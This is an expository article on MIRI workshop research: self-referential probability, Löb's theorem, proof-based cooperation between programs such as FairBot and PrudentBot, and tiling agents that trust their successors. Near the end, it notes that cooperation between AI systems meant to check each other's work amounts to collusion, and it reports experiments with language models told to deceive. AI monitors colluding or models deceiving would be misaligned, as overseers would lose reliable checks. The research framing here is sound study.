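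Kakutani's theorem then implies that some assignment ℙ belongs to f(ℙ). This ℙ gives probability 1 to every sentence on its own list, as the reflection principle requires. One reader noted that Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, and another found the infinite-dimensional version in a textbook.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof shows that ℙ exists but gives no way to compute it, and no program can compute it. Suppose a program always returned a fraction, above 1/2 for theorems of PA and below 1/2 for sentences that PA refutes. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the program's answer for D is not above 1/2". If the answer is above 1/2, PA can verify the run and refute D, so the answer should have been below 1/2. If the answer is not above 1/2, PA can verify that too and prove D, so the answer should have been above 1/2. Since a coherent ℙ that gives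 PA's axioms probability 1 also gives its theorems probability 1 and their negations 0, no program can compute ℙ even roughly. This holds even without the reflection principle.

A reflective system also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflection principle, written with the symbol P in place of ℙ. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised this problem by asking about the sentence G from above. Suppose the general statement did have probability 1. Applied to G, it implies that if P(⌜G⌝) < 1, then P gives the value 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so if P(⌜G⌝) were less than 1, it would also be 1. Hence P(⌜G⌝) = 1, and G is false. Since this follows from statements with probability 1, ℙ would have to give G probability 0, which contradicts the earlier result that ℙ(G) = 1.

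Christiano replied that the general statement has probability 0, even though it is true of ℙ and every particular sentence it calls for has probability 1. A person can follow the proof that ℙ(G) = 1, but the system cannot. The draft left open whether some weaker principle could be useful and also be one the system itself was certain of.

Christiano described the draft's result as a definition of truth, not of belief, and said that the framework assigns a positive probability to the axioms being inconsistent. Yudkowsky wrote that solving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

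### Readers check the draft

The draft misstated its main theorem. A commenter noticed that it gave the reflection principle only for sentences of the original language, which do not contain P. That version is trivial, because one can pick a single model and use only the probabilities 0 and 1. The draft wrote L for the original language and L′ for the extended one, and Fallenstein traced the error to a missing prime mark. He confirmed that the proof established the stronger statement, for L′. There the probabilities 0 and 1 do not suffice, because L′ contains sentences like "my probability is below 0.5". A revised draft was online by 26 March.

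The same commenter suspected that the paper had brought in a second language, since it had not shown that the original one could define ℙ. This objection still applied after the correction. The theory contains a symbol P and infinitely many sentences about it, but Tarski required more of a definition. How much that matters depends on what else is required of ℙ. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which arithmetical sentences always have their standard meaning. In that framework, arithmetic cannot define a probability function for the full language, because doing so would violate Tarski's theorem. The workshop's ℙ is less constrained, because it can put weight on nonstandard models and need not give every truth of arithmetic probability 1.

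Some theories have axiom schemes, which supply an axiom for each formula of the language. Fallenstein also found that the draft did not let those formulas contain P, so in set theory, for example, one could not use P to pick out the members of a set. Fallenstein suggested allowing P in them whenever T is consistent with the list of statements about P for every coherent ℙ, and Christiano agreed that this looked as if it would work.

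The reader Gary Drescher raised a more serious problem, about decisions, with a variant of the "five and ten" puzzle. Let G now be equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1", so that ℙ(G) = 0.1. An agent can choose option B, which pays 5, or option A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and so is worth 9 on average. Suppose that the agent evaluates A by the probability of G *given that it chooses A*, and that it will in fact choose B. Then choosing A has probability 0. Inside the theory, P gives it at most an infinitesimal value, so the conditional probability is a ratio of two infinitesimals, which can be anything. If the ratio makes G 60 per cent likely given A, A seems to be worth only 4. The agent then chooses B, as assumed, and the assignment is consistent.

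Fallenstein had run into a similar problem, and concluded that the reflection principle was too weak for reasoning about actions the agent does not take. Requiring reflection for those actions too would not help, because in the imagined world where the agent chose A, A would have to be the best choice, which it might not be. Fallenstein suggested starting with an easier case, in which agents calculate the expected payoff of each action directly, without conditioning on choosing it. When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

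Two years later, this approach to games led to *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), a separate paper that replaced the probabilities of sentences with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. The oracle may answer at random when a program's probability of a given output exactly equals the threshold in the question, much as W has to be at exactly 0.3. In 2025, Jessica Taylor returned to a related circularity with Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, constructed a broad class of game strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

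When MIRI released the draft, it also announced a paper applying the result to set theory, but that paper does not appear to have come out. Naive set theory lets every property define a set, which leads to a contradiction because the set R of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself exactly when it doesn't. Yudkowsky hoped for a version in which every property φ had a set S such that the probability of x being in S equalled the probability of φ(x). R would then contain itself with probability 1/2. He warned that this work was at an even earlier stage than the draft and might easily fail. Christiano thought it could be done, but not by simply adding axioms to the existing theorem, since most coherent assignments would contradict them. A commenter later asked what had happened to the idea and received no answer about it.

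### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem causes the Löbian obstacle, so participants at the April 2013 workshop worked on whether the theorem has a probabilistic counterpart. Armstrong published the answer on 26 April. The counterpart would be that, for any a below 1, a system that proves □ₐQ → Q also proves Q, where □ₐQ means "P(⌜Q⌝) ≥ 1 − a".

Armstrong followed the usual proof to see where it broke. The proof relies on the fact that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. In a reflective system, this holds only approximately. If the probability of A is at least 1 − a, the system can be nearly certain only that it is at least 1 − a − b, where b can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 1 − b, then Q". After the approximate step, one can derive Q only from a slightly higher probability of L.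 This result is slightly weaker than L, so the proof cannot continue.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample, since a different proof might still have worked. Let F be a contradiction. The system proves ¬F, so for any a below 1 it also proves P(⌜¬F⌝) ≥ a. If it can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add to 1, it also proves P(⌜F⌝) ≤ 1 − a. For any b smaller than a, the system therefore refutes □_bF, and a refuted statement implies everything, including F. So the system proves □_bF → F while also disproving F.

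In ordinary logic this argument fails at the step from ¬F to "F is not provable", because a consistent theory cannot prove that anything is unprovable in it. Low probability is easier to establish than unprovability. Armstrong concluded that an agent could trust identical copies of itself to within an arbitrarily small error if someone found a P that was both well defined and computable. He called finding one "not a trivial task", and by the argument about D it is impossible if P must be right about every theorem of PA.

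Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable by Löb's theorem. Without that theorem, the status of the probabilistic version is less clear. This version is a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) > a", for some a between 0 and 1. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, an August 2014 post that grew out of a small workshop in Seattle, found that the reflection principle allows G to have probability 0, a or 1 and does not obviously narrow the choice further.

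The author had hoped to settle the matter with a probabilistic Löb's theorem. The attempt used a sentence L equivalent to "if P(⌜L⌝) > 0, then P(⌜θ⌝) = 1", where θ is any sentence. One can show from outside the system that this conditional is true of ℙ, yet L has probability 0 if ℙ(θ) is less than 1. To verify the conditional, the system would have to establish that P(⌜L⌝) is exactly 0 or that P(⌜θ⌝) is exactly 1, and it has only approximate access to either number.

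### Academic response and later use

Christiano presented the result to logicians at Harvard on 15 October 2013. MIRI's announcement of the video, *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), credited the approach to him and its development to a series of workshops. John Baez, a mathematical physicist with a large online readership, wrote a short post about the draft on Google+ and then a longer one on his blog. He at first thought that the third condition for coherence was unnecessary. According to *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014), he had also reported on a meeting about the subject by March 2014.

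Beyond this informal interest, the subject had a literature in philosophical logic, where Catrin Campbell-Moore cited the draft in her own work. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, she adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves liar-like sentences without a truth value. For such a sentence, her semantics may establish only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1. This is close to the second response that the MIRI draft had described as unsatisfying. The draft gives each sentence an exact probability but allows small errors about those probabilities, whereas Campbell-Moore avoids the errors by leaving some probabilities undetermined.

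In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2019), Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb started from another theory of truth, which repeatedly recalculates the truth value of every sentence. "0 = 0" settles as true, while the liar sentence keeps switching between true and false. They assigned each sentence a probability that tracks how often it comes out true.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) investigates which basic laws such probabilities could obey, and reaches results similar to the workshop's limit on self-knowledge. One candidate law is that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". Suppose λ has probability 1. By the law, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1, and it implies ¬λ. Then λ and ¬λ both have probability 1, which is impossible. So λ does not have probability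 1, which proves λ. But the system gives probability 1 to everything provable, including λ, which is a contradiction. It arises because the system gives probability 1 even to conclusions drawn from the law itself, so the law could still be true of some probability assignment without being provable. The workshop's reflection principle is in a similar position.

The principle became a property that MIRI's later methods could be expected to satisfy. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* considers programs whose probabilities for mathematical sentences improve with time. A commenter observed that if programs with a certain consistency property existed, their beliefs about themselves would obey Christiano's principle. Logical inductors, which MIRI announced in 2016, are computable and learn accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs while avoiding the paradoxes.

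## April 2013: programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that must approve its successor, but participants at the April 2013 workshop used it to design programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each can prove that the other will.

### A dilemma between programs

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows a common set of payoffs, with the row player's points first.

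| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

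In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players should cooperate anyway if each knows the other is rational. Each can expect the other to reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 1 point each. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. The argument is controversial, since two players can be very similar and still choose differently.

A stronger assumption is that the players can inspect each other. In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested modelling them as computer programs that exchange their code before the game, although he thought cooperation irrational. In this version each person writes a program that receives the other program's source code, outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and earns points for its author. The usual argument for defection no longer works, because changing one program may also change what the other does.

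R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently found a program that takes advantage of this. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result and introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither author could earn more by submitting a different one. Two copies of the McAfee–Howard program are an equilibrium because each author earns 3 points, and an author who submitted anything else would face defection and earn at most 1.

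*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the paper that came out of the April workshop, calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. Any difference in the code prevents cooperation, even if the two programs do exactly the same thing. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate each one. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this in the simplest way, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

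### What existed before the workshop

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev suggested having the programs look for proofs. His post *AI cooperation in practice* describes two programs that know their own code and each other's. Each checks every proof up to an enormous length, and cooperates if it finds one showing that both programs make the same choice. Slepnev used Löb's theorem to argue tentatively that the two would cooperate, even if they used different proof systems, but he warned that he had studied the subject for only four days. One commenter proposed reducing the computation by having the programs give each other proofs, so that each has to check only one.

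*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter version of the workshop's paper, credits the proof of cooperation to an unpublished 2012 draft by Slepnev. Also in 2012, Patrick LaVictoire, then a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a series of posts called *Decision Theories*, in which he compared several theories of rational choice by turning them into programs for a tournament. He arrived at a program called Masquerade, which did almost everything he wanted but did not cooperate with the simplest version of Slepnev's program.

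In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2013 post announcing the paper of the same name, LaVictoire recalled that the group found nothing better than Masquerade until Bárász and Herreshoff had written software to work out the result of a match. The group then found PrudentBot, the paper's main new program. The paper's acknowledgements record only that the project developed at the April workshop, so the dates and exact order of the work are unclear. It is fairly clear, though, that Slepnev's program and the proof that it cooperates with itself came first, and that the April group added PrudentBot, the software and a general theory of such programs.

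### FairBot

The paper's version of Slepnev's program is FairBot. It cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The diagonal lemma lets FairBot refer to itself in this way.

If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The paper calls FairBot unexploitable for this reason. FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In either case, each program would be responding correctly to the other.

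Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from FairBot's code that if A is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. So PA proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Both copies find this proof and cooperate.

The same result holds for two FairBots with different code. Let A now be the statement "the first cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

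1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, from the two programs' code.
2. PA ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), by lines 3 and 2.
5. PA ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The corresponding argument for defection does not work. A FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects if there is no such proof. PA cannot prove that anything is unprovable in PA, so it never proves that either program defects.

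Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and still cooperate. They can even use theories that contradict each other. If one adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, both can prove everything that PA proves, which is enough to show that they cooperate.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 3 points when it could have had 5. Bárász and colleagues think that seeing this as a virtue is a mistake that comes from treating every opponent as a person. They give the deliberately silly example of someone with a cold who would rather stay home than infect others. The virus "cooperated" in the sense that it could have mutated and made its host much sicker but did not, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to return the favour.

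LaVictoire's post makes the same point about rocks that happen not to fall on people. He adds that if a player cares how the opponent fares, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. This seems to answer the moral objection well, but it also means that PrudentBot is an improvement only for players who care about nothing but their own points.

PrudentBot cooperates with X if it passes two tests:

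- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. It is weaker than PA₁, the theory from the discussion of the Löbian obstacle.

The table shows how FairBot and PrudentBot do against four opponents. The number is what the program in the left-hand column earns.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
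|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | Both cooperate: 3 | Both cooperate: 3 | Both cooperate: 3 | Both defect: 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | Both cooperate: 3 | Both cooperate: 3 | Only CooperateBot cooperates: 5 | Both defect: 1 |

DefectBot fails PrudentBot's first test and CooperateBot fails the second. FairBot passes both. For the second test, FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. But PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would then be inconsistent. PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That proof can be checked in PA, so PA proves that FairBot passes the second test, and only the first remains. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.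 This is line 1 of the argument for two FairBots, and the rest follows as before.

PrudentBot passes its own second test for the same reason. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. Löb's theorem then shows that two PrudentBots cooperate.

### How a computer works out a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent decides by a formula of provability logic, which may mention what the opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. Let p mean "the opponent cooperates with me" and q mean "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". FairBot's formula is □p, and PrudentBot's is

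□p and □(¬□⊥ → ¬q).

The second part means that PA proves ¬q from the assumption that PA is consistent, or in other words, that PA+1 proves ¬q. Every p and q must be inside a □, so a modal agent responds only to what is provable about its opponent, not directly to what its opponent does.

That restriction ensures that every match between modal agents has exactly one outcome. If programs could respond directly to each other's moves, two that copied each other could consistently both cooperate or both defect. If one copied and the other did the opposite, no outcome would be consistent. *A primer on provability logic* explains the theorem that guarantees a single outcome for modal agents. A set of sentences defined in terms of each other only inside boxes has a solution that a program can compute, and PA proves any two solutions equivalent.

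Kripke semantics offers one way to calculate the solution, level by level. At level 0, every sentence that begins with □ counts as true. At each later level, □A counts as true if A was true at all earlier levels. The agents' moves depend only on sentences inside boxes, so the earlier levels determine the next one. Here C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
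|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C | C |
| 2 and above | C | D | C | D |

Level 0 describes an imaginary case in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and each higher level makes one more theory consistent. The agents' moves always stop changing after finitely many levels. Since these theories are in fact all consistent, the agents really make the moves they settle on.

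This calculation also explains why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If its second test used PA instead, it would require □¬q. The altered program would cooperate with DefectBot at level 0, because all sentences with boxes count as true there. When the program faced its copy, □¬q would therefore be false from level 1 on, and both copies would defect at all of those levels.

Bárász and Herreshoff's Haskell program does this kind of calculation without searching through proofs, and the group used it to check the paper's examples. In general the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long, but the formulas in the paper were short enough that this didn't matter.

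The theory also shows that PrudentBot could not be much simpler. A modal agent whose choice depends only on how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. FairBot and CooperateBot then both provably cooperate with the agent, so it must treat them alike. PrudentBot can tell them apart only by checking how they treat a third program.

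### No best program

The group looked for a sense in which PrudentBot, or any other modal agent, was the best possible, but did not find one. The search is hopeless among all programs, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. The paper gives three examples of similar problems among modal agents.

TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 points against TrollBot, while PrudentBot scores 1. An agent can therefore lose points against TrollBot because it sensibly defects against DefectBot.

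JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. An ordinary program could exploit it by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond only to behaviour, and JustBot behaves exactly as FairBot does.

WaitFairBot cooperates with an opponent only if a sufficiently strong theory proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The required strength can be arbitrarily high, but each modal agent can use only theories up to some fixed strength. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore fails to cooperate with some version of WaitFairBot.

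TrollBot and JustBot are contrived, and the paper argues that one should not expect to meet them in practice. It doesn't prove this, and it leaves open whether a useful definition of "best" exists. LaVictoire claimed only that a finite version of PrudentBot would be a reasonable program to submit.

WaitFairBot is more closely related to a practical worry raised in a comment on LaVictoire's post. The commenter worried that an agent that defects whenever it can't prove anything will in practice defect against anyone much smarter than itself. The reply was that this depends on how the smarter program uses its intelligence. It can look for simple proofs first, act as soon as it finds one, and save harder reasoning for when those fail. A weaker opponent can then predict what it will do in the simple cases.

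The paper's setting is also very artificial. Both programs must receive the other's true source code and can search for proofs without limit. A real program that searched this way would never stop if no proof existed. Bárász and colleagues wrote that all their theorems carry over to programs that give up after some large number of steps, but the searches might still be impossibly long. They said they had shown that a better approach to decisions is possible, but not that it is practical.

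The methods also don't extend easily to other games. If a game has several good outcomes, FairBot-like programs still have to coordinate on one of them, and bargaining among three players is even harder.

### September 2013: from games to decisions

The April group was partly inspired by Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices very reliably. The being offers a person a visible $1,000 and a closed box, and it has put $1 million in the box only if it predicted that the person would leave the $1,000 behind. A predictor that reads a program's code is much like an opponent in the program game.

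Participants in the September 2013 workshop returned to these questions about choice. Slepnev and LaVictoire attended, as did Gary Drescher and the independent researcher Wei Dai. MIRI reports that they built on the April work and made "some progress" on formalizing updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any evidence, even if a different action looks better afterwards.

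The group also devised the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, in which the closed box contains a number and pays $1 million if that number is prime. The predictor chooses a prime if it expects the player to take only that box, and a composite number if it expects the player to take both. A lottery has independently drawn the same number, and the lottery pays $2 million if the number is composite. Taking both boxes would be evidence of having won the lottery, but it could not have affected the draw. The puzzle separates theories that recommend an action because it would be good news from theories that recommend an action based on what the choice determines.

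MIRI names no theorem from the September meeting, which seems to have mattered more for its problems than for its results. The tools from April did prove useful for this subject. *A primer on provability logic* reports that Slepnev later proposed stating a version of updateless decision theory in provability logic, and agrees that this was the right tool.

### Provers with limited time

Showing that the April results also hold for real programs required a separate theorem. The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a proof that a given sentence is provable, and that proof might be too long for a program that checks only proofs of up to k symbols.

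Andrew Critch, who had attended the April workshop, published a version of Löb's theorem for such programs in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In simplified form, suppose a theory proves that, for every k above some size, the sentence p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. If the theory can also handle proofs efficiently enough, it proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

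Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". The theory has a single proof, of fixed length, that p(k) holds for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the symbols needed to write k, which has only about log k digits. For large k the whole proof therefore fits well within k symbols, and the program finds it.

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell developed the subject further in 2022, calling it open-source game theory. They gave the limited version of FairBot the name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also considered CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot.

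Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered the question for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their system adds an axiom to PA that "cooperate" and "defect" stand for 0 and 1, in an unspecified order. Swapping the two words throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperates" and "defects" throughout such a proof turns it into a proof that DupocBot defects, which is what CupodBot looks for. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible in a system that proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and earns 5 points, while CupodBot cooperates by default and earns nothing.

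The same symmetry implies that two CupodBots must defect against each other if their limit is large enough for two DupocBots to cooperate. This is more surprising, because CupodBot gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and so sounds more generous. But by Löb's theorem, each copy finds a proof that the other defects.

Duclaux and colleagues also found that one of the examples in the 2022 paper was wrong. They wrote their framework in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Earlier in 2026, someone named Berns had written the April workshop's modal agents in Lean, without limits on the length of proofs.

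Some kinds of proof-based cooperation turned out not to need Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes several alternatives. In the first, A is the statement that one program cooperates, and B is the statement that the other does. The first program cooperates exactly when it can prove A → B, and the second cooperates when it can prove A.

1. The first program cooperates only if it has found a proof, and the theory can verify any such proof. So the theory proves A → □A.
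2. By the second program's code, the theory proves □A → B, and therefore A → B.
3. This is the proof that the first program was looking for, so A holds and is provable.
4. The second program finds the proof of A and cooperates too.

The method requires the first program never to cooperate for reasons that the second cannot verify.

### Partial information and language models

In practice, programs rarely have complete access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the opponent's source code with a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. They proved that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

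In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in a simulated population where more successful programs became more common. They did not regard this as good news, because they were concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, and for such systems cooperation in the game represents collusion.

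Other researchers have let language models write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and about 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

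Next, they had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other in ten successive matches and revise the programs after each one. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Simulated evolution had stable outcomes both for models told to cooperate honestly and for models told to deceive. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, models told only to maximise their own score took over the population.

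These experiments used repeated games, in which a program can reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves and so cooperate successfully without reading any code. The workshop's one-shot game has no earlier moves to respond to, which is why FairBot needs a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and left open whether code written by language models could be verified this way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses no proofs. It has language models read and interpret the other player's program, which is more practical than searching for a proof in PA but lacks the guarantee that FairBot's cooperation depends on.

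## 2012 to 2014: can an agent trust its successor's reasoning?

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but the theorem is an obstacle for an agent that wants to build a successor. Participants in most of the early workshops looked for a way around it. They started from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that MIRI released as a draft in June 2013. An agent tiles if it approves the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, which in turn approve agents like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

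The two authors began the research. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined it substantially with Bárász and Christiano in November 2012, and refined it further in April 2013. MIRI reports that participants at the April meeting improved parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's proposed approach to the obstacle.

The paper sets two conditions that exclude easy answers. First, a parent must not work out in advance exactly what its child will do, since a child that the parent can fully predict is hardly smarter than the parent. The parent may prove only general facts, for example that the child's motors never move without a valid proof. Second, the agent must treat itself as part of the world, because an agent that may not change itself in some way could build an outside machine with the same effect. If the agent could separate itself from everything outside,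 it could easily avoid the obstacle by allowing an outside action if the action achieves the goal, and a change to itself if it would afterwards take only actions that pass this same test.

The problem also arises without self-modification. One commenter on the announcement noted that an agent gathering information already relies on its future self to use that information well.

### Rules that approve everything or nothing

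Nate Soares, then at Google, published *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* on 13 December 2013, the day before the December workshop opened. It describes several natural but unsuccessful ways to let the parent infer Good(b), the sentence that action b achieves the goal, from □Good(b).

One attempted fix lets the agent act on a looser condition ψ(b), equivalent to "Good(b), or ψ(b) is provable", but the agent then approves every action, including disastrous ones. The definition makes □ψ(b) → ψ(b) provable, so by Löb's theorem ψ(b) is provable for every b, and the agent never has to prove Good(b).

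Another fix is to accept b if, for some number k, there are k nested levels of proof that b is good (a proof that there is a proof, and so on). The parent then knows that the child has proved that some such k exists. But to approve the child, the parent needs such a k to actually exist. Inferring this from the child's proof requires the reflection principle again, so the original obstacle remains.

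The third fix avoids self-trust altogether. Take an endless chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each Tₙ consists of PA and the reflection principle for the next theory. No theory trusts itself, and none is last in line, so the chain never runs out as PA₁₀₀ does. (Starting with a theory indexed by an infinite ordinal would not prevent that, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.)

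All the theories in this chain are inconsistent. T₀ can prove that any contradiction derivable in T₀ is also derivable in T₁, by adding 1 to every index in the proof. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

At the December 2013 workshop, Will Sawin and Fallenstein found a more general reason, which Stiennon wrote up in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. They showed that when the axioms of a family of theories mention what members of the family can prove, the definition has only one solution, up to equivalence. To prove this, suppose PA proves that two solutions agree. Every theory in the family includes PA, so every theory can prove this agreement, which makes the two versions of its axioms equivalent. The solutions therefore do agree. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem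 PA proves the agreement outright.

For the endless chain, one solution is to let every theory be inconsistent. Tₙ can then prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves a contradiction, and because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it proves the contradiction too. This fits the definition, so by the uniqueness result it is the only solution. Löb's theorem also follows from the uniqueness result, which is therefore a restatement of the theorem. Stiennon remarked that the result might already be in the literature.

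### A chain that cannot see its own length

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by attaching a guard to each axiom of trust. Let ψ(n) now be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory, much stronger than PA. The axioms of Tₙ are those of PA and, for every statement A,

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁A → A),

where □ₙ₊₁A means that Tₙ₊₁ proves A.

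If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by decoding n and checking that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. So each theory trusts the next. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for *all* n, because that would prove ZF consistent. T₀ therefore can't know that the guards still hold after all the indices in a proof are raised, so the argument that ruled out the simpler chain fails here.

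The guarded chain is consistent, and every theory in it includes all of PA. An agent can use it to build a successor that builds a successor, forever, without trust dropping below a fixed level. In that sense the chain overcomes the Löbian obstacle. But an agent using T₀ would be certain that ZF is inconsistent, which is a false belief. T₀ proves that if all the guards held, the earlier argument would produce a contradiction. It therefore proves that some guard fails, and a guard can fail only if ZF is inconsistent.

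Logicians had studied a very similar construction. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) describe Albert Visser's method for constructing a computable sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the reflection principle for the next. Their version of the proof also makes the axioms depend on a search for contradictions in ZF, and Visser's theories, too, prove false statements.

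### The procrastination paradox

*The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from the December workshop, gives a case where trust of this kind makes an agent fail at a simple task, and not just hold a false belief about set theory that it never has to act on.

The goal is for some agent to press a button, no matter when. Agent 0 can press the button, or leave it alone and build agent 1, which has the same choice, and so on. Agent n first uses the theory Tₙ to look for a proof that the button will get pressed even if agent n leaves it alone, and presses the button only if it finds no such proof. Agent n can then reason as follows.

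1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent n + 1 presses it, the goal is achieved.
3. If agent n + 1 leaves it alone, it has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that somebody will press the button later. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so somebody will.
4. In both cases the button gets pressed without agent n pressing it.

Agent n therefore does not press the button. Neither does any other agent, even though each agent's theory proves that some agent will.

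One reader objected that this is just a recursion with no base case. The chain is one, but each agent's conclusion follows from the axiom of trust, so no agent makes an error that can be detected within its own theory. The theories are consistent and therefore have models, but every model includes moments later than every ordinary number, and the button is pressed at one of them.

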